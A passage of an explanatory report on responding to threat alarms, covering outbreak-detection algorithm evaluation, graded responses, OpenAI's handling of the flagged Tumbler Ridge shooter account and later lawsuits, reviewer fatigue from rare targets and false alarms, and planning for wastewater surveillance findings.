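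An operator can also overload whoever receives its alarms. American law requires online platforms that find sexual abuse images of children to report them to a national clearing house, which forwards the reports to the police. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found poor-quality reports and overloaded police in this system. OpenAI alone made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency*. These reports concern a different crime from violence, and most may be correct, but a police force with too few investigators has to leave even some correct reports unread.

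### Ranking algorithms by the lives they save

When an outbreak algorithm is scored by ordinary sensitivity, detecting an attack on the second day counts the same as detecting it on the ninth. The Massachusetts study corrected this with outcome-weighted ROC curves. The researchers added 1,095 simulated attacks, three starting on each day of 2003, to the real records of about 250,000 patients, and compared seven algorithms on them. They counted an attack as missed if an algorithm had not detected it by the tenth day, because doctors would have found it by then.

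The researchers scored each detected attack by the share of lives that detection on that day would save. Missed attacks scored zero, and the average score replaced sensitivity on the vertical axis. In an invented example, an algorithm detects four of ten attacks early enough to save all the lives that can be saved, detects another four when only 30% of those lives can still be saved, and misses two. Its ordinary sensitivity is 80%, but its weighted sensitivity is 52%. The researchers repeated the calculation for costs and for quality-adjusted life years, which weight each extra year of life by the person's health.

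Detection on any of the first three days saved about 1,400 lives. After that, delays did more damage, with a delay from day 4 to day 5 doing more than one from day 1 to day 2. If an algorithm waits a day for better evidence, the delay may therefore do very little harm at the start of an outbreak but a great deal later.

A time-series algorithm ranked first for lives, life years and costs when the researchers compared algorithms by the area under the weighted curve. But this area included false-alarm rates of up to one a day, which no health department would accept, and the researchers had to extend some of the curves to reach that rate. When they counted only the part with at most one false alarm every ten days, the time-series algorithm did relatively poorly and a version of the space-time scan statistic ranked first. The researchers acknowledged that the ten-day limit was arbitrary, but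 a health department has to choose some limit before it can choose an algorithm.

If there is one attack a century, that limit allows about 3,650 false alarms per attack. Under the decision rule, if $18 billion is at stake and the algorithm always detects the attack in time, the department could spend up to about $5 million on each alarm. That would easily pay for a day of phone calls and laboratory tests, but not for giving antibiotics to 2.5 million people.

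### Matching the response to the evidence

An operator does not have to choose between ignoring an alarm and responding in full. In a graded response, weak evidence triggers cheap, reversible steps, and only strong evidence triggers costly ones. Each step has its own threshold, calculated from what it adds to the steps before it. The figures here are invented:

| Step | Added cost if needless | Added harm averted if the attack is real | Odds needed |
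|---|---|---|---|
| Retest the sample and ring hospitals | $10,000 | $1 billion | 1 to 100,000 |
| Alert doctors and move drug supplies | $1 million | $4 billion | 1 to 4,000 |
| Give antibiotics to the whole city | $250 million | $5 billion | 1 to 20 |

An alarm with odds of 1 to 1,000 of being real justifies alerting doctors but not handing out antibiotics. If an independent test with a likelihood ratio of 95 is also positive, the odds rise to about 1 to 11, and handing out antibiotics becomes worthwhile. A negative result would let officials cancel the alert after spending about $1 million.

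The less disruptive steps should produce evidence as well as protection. Calling hospitals does both, because a doctor who knows what to look for may find the first patient. These steps should also be reversible, so that officials can undo them when better evidence arrives. Anthropic's choice to block broadly when it launched Claude Fable 5 partly followed this logic, because falling back to another model is a small inconvenience for most users.

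Graded responses can lead officials to stay on the early steps for too long. If each new piece of evidence is slightly too weak to justify the next step, they can keep investigating until it is too late to act. An operator can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand what evidence each step requires and how long staff may wait for it.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI had to make such a decision about a ChatGPT user whose conversations involved gun violence. An automated system flagged the account, and staff reviewed it and banned the user without telling the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. The victims were her mother and brother, five students at the local secondary school and an educational assistant. She then killed herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight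 Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

The detector had worked, and the miss happened at the last stage of the response. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canadian ministers that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for contacting the police. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that staff had debated contacting the police. The people suing OpenAI claim that two reviewers considered her a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

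O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a method and a date. She added that the company would refer the same account if it were discovered today. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the revised standard as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Reviewers therefore no longer need to see explicit planning, but the risk still has to be imminent.

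An attack's imminence is separate from its probability. A user who is likely to attack somebody in eight months may be more dangerous than one who has a small chance of doing so tomorrow. The later attack leaves more time for police or doctors to intervene, but also more time for the user to abandon the idea or for somebody else to notice. The decision rule would include all of this in the odds and the averted harm, rather than requiring imminence separately.

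Suppose a needless referral does the equivalent of $100,000 of harm to the user and the police, and an attack does $100 million. If a referral has a one-in-five chance of preventing a real attack, it averts $20 million of harm on average when the threat is real, so under the rule it is justified when the odds of a real threat are at least 1 to 200. If the chance is only one in 20, the odds must be at least 1 to 50.

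Nobody knows which chance is closer to the truth. TechCrunch reports that the local police already knew Van Rootselaar was unstable, because they had been called to her home after she started a fire. A referral might have revealed an interest in shootings that they had not suspected, or it might have added little to what they knew.

After the ban, she kept using ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. A ban is easy for OpenAI to impose, but it doesn't warn anyone who could intervene or give reviewers more evidence. OpenAI has since added intermediate steps. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. Since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's also get an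 alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence.

### The lawsuits

Families of the victims filed the first seven lawsuits in a federal court in California. Staff and students from the school filed 30 more in September 2026 (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's government also sued that month, and its attorney general complained that OpenAI would not share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

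By 19 November there were 41 lawsuits. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, sets out both sides' arguments. The plaintiffs say OpenAI was negligent and should have warned the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reply that neither they nor ChatGPT are licensed psychotherapists and that they had no duty to warn anyone. They also argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots as it covers books and video games. Altman had earlier written to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company did not alert the police.

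On 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected OpenAI's request to keep all the conversations sealed. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she ordered their release on 8 December, except for passages about making weapons and explosives. The conversations should help outsiders judge how strong the evidence was in June 2025, although readers will already know what happened next.

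### Privacy and mistaken referrals

OpenAI's main argument for a high threshold is that hundreds of millions of people use its products responsibly and expect privacy. Many of them write about violence because they are frightened, angry or working on a novel. Cheon and colleagues warn that referrals can lead to investigations of people who have only confided dangerous thoughts. They would permit a referral only when the potential harm is serious and the company's judgement rests on facts or good faith, and they would normally require an identifiable target. They also want a person to review every case before it is referred.

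A mistaken referral can do far more harm than wasting an hour of police time. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says that he is not guilty and that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

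Even a trial may not establish whether this alarm saved a child or put an innocent man in jail, because an arrest prevents the event that would have proved the alarm right. The decision rule also adds up harms and benefits that fall on different people. A man wrongly held for 54 days doesn't benefit when another referral prevents an attack, so a court may reasonably demand stronger evidence than the rule requires.

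The Tumbler Ridge case shows that OpenAI's old threshold could miss a killer, but we can't tell from one known miss how many similar flags were harmless. The public learned about this account because of the shooting, and would not normally hear about a flagged user who never hurt anybody. OpenAI has not published how many users its staff banned on similar evidence. If they had banned 1,000 and one became a killer, the odds for each would be about 1 to 1,000, too low to justify a referral in the example above. If they had banned only 40, the odds would be 1 to 39, and they should have referred all of them.

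OpenAI has published one count of its referrals to law enforcement, reporting more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. That is about two a day, or roughly one per million users at most. The company says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not say how many led to arrests or charges, which countries received them, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

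OpenAI plans to publish safety reports every six months, with the first due in early 2027. To judge the threshold, readers would need to know how many accounts staff reviewed, how many they referred, and what the police found in each group of cases. They would also need a follow-up of some users whom staff decided not to refer, because otherwise missed threats will be counted only if they make the news.

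## How people respond to frequent false alarms

People review the alarms from every detector in the earlier sections, and frequent false alarms can make them worse at it. They may overlook a real threat because they rarely see one, stop responding to warnings, or accept whatever the machine suggests. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, airports, medicine and weather forecasting, so nobody knows how large these effects are among people who review biological alarms or flagged AI conversations.

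### Missing what is rarely there

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, as Chen and Howe (2016) note in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. In later experiments, miss rates rose from about 10% to 30–40%.

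When targets are rare, people seem to miss more of them because they want more evidence before saying "yes", rather than because they become worse at recognising them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people raised their threshold by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not consistently change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts.

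A higher threshold makes sense, up to a point, when threats are rare. Suppose that when half of all items are threats, a reviewer recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless items. Threats then fall to 1% of items. If the evidence for threats and for harmless items follows bell curves of equal width, the reviewer would make the fewest mistakes by raising the threshold until false flags fall to about one harmless item in 1,000, even though they would then miss about 70% of the threats. But minimising the number of mistakes gives a miss and a false flag equal weight, and a missed catastrophe is far worse.

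Training does not seem to stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. The effect was larger in experiments that told participants after every answer whether they had been right. Someone who dismisses a flagged conversation or a strange DNA sequence rarely finds out whether they were right, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect for these reviewers. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead broadened their idea of the target as it became rarer, which would produce extra false alarms rather than extra misses.

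Few experiments have used targets as rare as real threats. In most experiments, 2% to 5% of items contained a target. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, studied rarer targets using data from millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security. Players found only 27% of the illegal items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, compared with 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. However, players faced no real consequences for missing a bomb.

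Reviewers respond to the share of alarms in their queue that are real, which is the detector's precision rather than the base rate. Higher precision saves them time and, by making real threats more common in the queue, probably also makes them less likely to dismiss one. A misuse classifier with a precision of 0.02% would give its reviewers one real threat in 5,000 flags, a lower rate than almost any that psychologists have tested.

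### What reviewers' mistakes do to the system

If a detector flags 99% of threats and reviewers recognise 70% of the threats it flags, the whole system catches about 69% of threats (99% × 70%). Raising the detector's sensitivity to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point, while raising the proportion of flagged threats that reviewers recognise to 80% would add about ten.

This can also change the best threshold for the detector. In the last section, a strict threshold helped when staff had no time to read every alarm. It can help even when they do have time, if fewer false alarms make them more alert. The reviewers' figures here are invented:

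| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Threats the detector flags | 99% | 90% |
| False alarms per million cases | 1,000 | 100 |
| Flagged threats that reviewers recognise | 70% | 90% |
| Threats the whole system catches | 69% | 81% |

The high threshold is better here if the reviewers recognise more than 77% of the threats flagged at that setting, but an operator who tested only the software would choose the low threshold.

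People sometimes set aside a real alarm for reasons other than frequent false alarms. The OpenAI reviewers who looked at the Tumbler Ridge killer's account were applying a written standard for when to call the police, and a fully alert reviewer might also have decided not to call.

### Crying wolf

In the cry-wolf effect, people respond less to warnings after false alarms. The best evidence outside the laboratory comes from tornadoes, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used casualty records from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas of the United States. After allowing for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to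 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

Those are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter had no data on whether people ignored the warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people, within a month of a warning, what they had done. A county's real false-alarm ratio predicted whether people took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. If people don't know that their county has many false alarms, it is hard to see how distrust could explain their behaviour, and some other difference between the counties may be responsible.

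*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such relationship in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. But the average participant lived in a county where about 87% of warnings had been false, and for about 30% of participants, every local warning in the previous five years had been false. Because so few counties had warnings that were usually right, the surveys were a poor test of what happens when false alarms become rarer. Trainor and colleagues add that most older research on hurricanes, floods and other hazards found no cry-wolf effect.

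In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, participants decided whether to salt roads against ice, with advice from a computer. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that 29 of 45 recommendations to salt (64%) were false alarms in the normal version, and 38 of 56 (68%) were in another version. Participants trusted the second version less and followed its advice less often. The effect was moderate, but so was the increase in false alarms. Lim and colleagues note that in the same experiment, reducing false alarms below the normal level did not significantly improve compliance.

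Together, these studies suggest that false alarms do some damage to public warnings, but less than forecasters have feared. I expect the damage to be greater for detectors of catastrophic threats.

Residents of Alabama know that tornadoes are real and can often see the storm, and sheltering takes only a few minutes. By contrast, every BioWatch alarm has been false, and city officials learned to disregard its alerts.

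Some of that caution is reasonable when a detector has poor precision. But people make a mistake if they respond in proportion to the chance that an alarm is real, as Lim and colleagues say participants did in earlier experiments. If one alarm in 1,000 is real and officials respond to one in 1,000, they will catch about 0.1% of threats. Under the decision rule in the last section, they should respond to all such alarms or to none, depending on how the harm from a missed threat compares with the harm from a needless response.

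Lost trust also makes public warnings less effective. Suppose each needless warning makes people 1% less likely to obey the next. After 50 needless warnings, compliance falls to about 61% of its original level, and a warning that would have averted $10 billion of harm averts about $6 billion. Retesting a sample or calling a hospital doesn't reduce this trust, because the public never hears about it.

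### Trusting the machine too much

People can also rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. A reviewer who approves an alarm without examining it adds no evidence. If a careful reviewer does as well as the second test in the section on confirmation, which recognised 95% of real threats and cleared 99% of false alarms, an alarm that the reviewer approves has a 9% chance of being a real threat. If the reviewer approves 20% of alarms unread, about 208 of every 1,000 false alarms get through instead of 10, and the chance falls to about 0.5%.

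Over-reliance on the software can also cause misses when it suggests closing an alarm. Suppose it wrongly recommends closing 10% of real alarms, and a careful reviewer would catch 70% of those errors. Then 3% of real alarms are missed. If the reviewer accepts half of the recommendations unread and checks the rest carefully, 6.5% are missed.

The evidence from threat detection is limited. The officers in the 1980 missile alert trusted a faulty display too much, while university security analysts working with an AI agent often disagreed with it. In medicine, AI tools have worked less well in practice than theory predicts, according to a research project summarised by Grantome. The researchers suspect that low prevalence is part of the reason and plan to test this.

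A reviewer can doubt a system's alarms and still assume that the cases it doesn't flag are safe. Both attitudes are usually reasonable, since most alarms are false and most unflagged cases are harmless, but both make it easier to miss a threat.

### Test images in airport baggage

Airports try to counter the low-prevalence effect by showing screeners fake threats. Software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of about 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a suspicious item, the system reveals whether it was a test.

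People seem to detect threats better when they see more of them. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners examined five sets of bags. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered test images through a search task, as airports do. Students searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. In one experiment, the tests raised the share of ordinary targets they found from 68% to 76%, without a significant rise in false alarms. In another, each student saw only one of the two letters in the tests and got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the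 target they had seen most often in tests, which may explain this result. Test images may therefore do little to help people find threats that nobody thought to include.

Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result with simulated breast scans. They compared two readers per scan with one reader who also saw many test scans, keeping the workload the same. The test scans increased both hits and false alarms, without convincingly improving readers' ability to tell positive scans from negative ones. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. A lower threshold for raising an alarm could still be worthwhile for catastrophic threats, where a miss could do so much harm, provided that somebody has time to check the extra alarms.

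Test images also measure how well each screener is doing. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. Screeners who found more test images also found more of the real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle through. Screeners found 79% of the auditors' items, a smaller share than they found of the test images, so someone who finds 90% of test images would not necessarily find 90% of real bombs. The study had no group without test images, so it could not show whether the images made screeners better at the job.

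Some test images are too easy because they look fake. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that a projected item sat at an unnatural angle in almost one image in six. It estimated that without this flaw the airport's miss rate on test images would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Buser and colleagues mention the more worrying possibility that screeners assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no test image. They recommend keeping the auditors' covert tests as well.

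An AI company could insert invented conversations into its reviewers' queue in the same way. With 1,000 alarms a week, a 3% test rate would add about 30 tests. Buser and colleagues found that comparing individual screeners even approximately took roughly 100 tests each, so a team of ten reviewers would need about eight months. The software would also have to identify each test before anybody called the police, or the company could mistake a test for a real threat, as NORAD did in 1979.

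### Other ways to help reviewers

Most other remedies for the low-prevalence effect have not worked well. Becker and colleagues list several that failed, including showing people which parts of an image they had not looked at, filming them, and making them wait before answering. The evidence on using two searchers is mixed, and Chen and Howe note that when one misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that many misses were hasty responses that people corrected when they had the chance. An "undo" button is easy to add, but later studies found that it did not remove the effect in harder searches.

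The effect disappeared when researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present. But people then pick something from every image, and when other researchers added a yes-or-no question afterwards, the effect came back. A team that can investigate only ten alarms a week has to choose ten anyway, so it could avoid the yes-or-no question by asking reviewers to rank alarms and sending the top ten for an independent test. This approach has not yet been shown to work in threat detection.

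Warnings can also include a probability, which made them more effective in LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Forecasters can estimate the chance of frost from long records, but an estimate for a biological attack might be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so an honest warning would have to give a wide range. It would probably be more useful if it also specified which step the evidence justified.

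Explaining false alarms may help preserve trust. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open because openness can reduce scepticism about the message and its source. Trainor and colleagues note that American forecasters had no system for telling the public that a tornado warning had been false, or why.

### Deciding what to do before the alarm

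In 2025, a contractor sequencing American wastewater found SARS-CoV-2 fragments with apparently synthetic material, as in the false alarm described earlier. The contractor reported that it could not rule out "something malicious". Public health leaders received the report just before a holiday weekend. It was full of jargon and did not explain how or why the contractor had collected the samples. Experts took several days to establish that the sequence came from laboratory contamination.

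The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) uses this case to argue for a programme called MetaBridge. It warns that officials may do nothing because they can't interpret a result, or may overreact to a false alarm and waste money and trust. The paper presents inaction as the more pressing problem.

MetaBridge would sort findings into levels of concern and attach agreed actions to each level. It would also settle in advance who gets the news, who has the authority to act and how quickly they must do so. Officials would have draft statements ready for the public, including some for findings that turn out to be harmless. The paper gives examples of how the place and the microbe should affect the response:

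| Finding in wastewater | Suggested interpretation |
|---|---|
| Anthrax in Uvalde, Texas | Expected, because it is common in the local environment |
| Japanese encephalitis virus in Miami | Unexpected, so investigate |
| Nipah virus in Nashville | Probably a laboratory error, so retest before acting |
| Engineered sequences in H5N1 bird flu | Urgent expert assessment |

This builds the base rate into the plan, so a tired official does not have to remember it. The Nashville entry also carries a risk, because the first real case of Nipah there would look just like a laboratory error. Retesting is sensible only if it happens quickly and someone is responsible for the result.

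The paper's best precedent is PulseNet, an American network that sequences bacteria from food poisoning cases. Health agencies introduced the technology in stages, along with shared methods and trained staff, and the paper credits it with preventing an estimated 270,000 illnesses. But food poisoning is common, so PulseNet's staff get regular practice on real outbreaks. People who watch for engineered viruses would have to practice through exercises.

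MetaBridge is still a proposal and has no measured results, but exercises could provide some. An organiser could send one health department a technical report like the contractor's, send another the same finding with a level of concern and a list of actions, and time how long each takes to decide. Some exercises should simulate a real threat and others contamination, because a plan that only speeds up the response could make overreaction worse.
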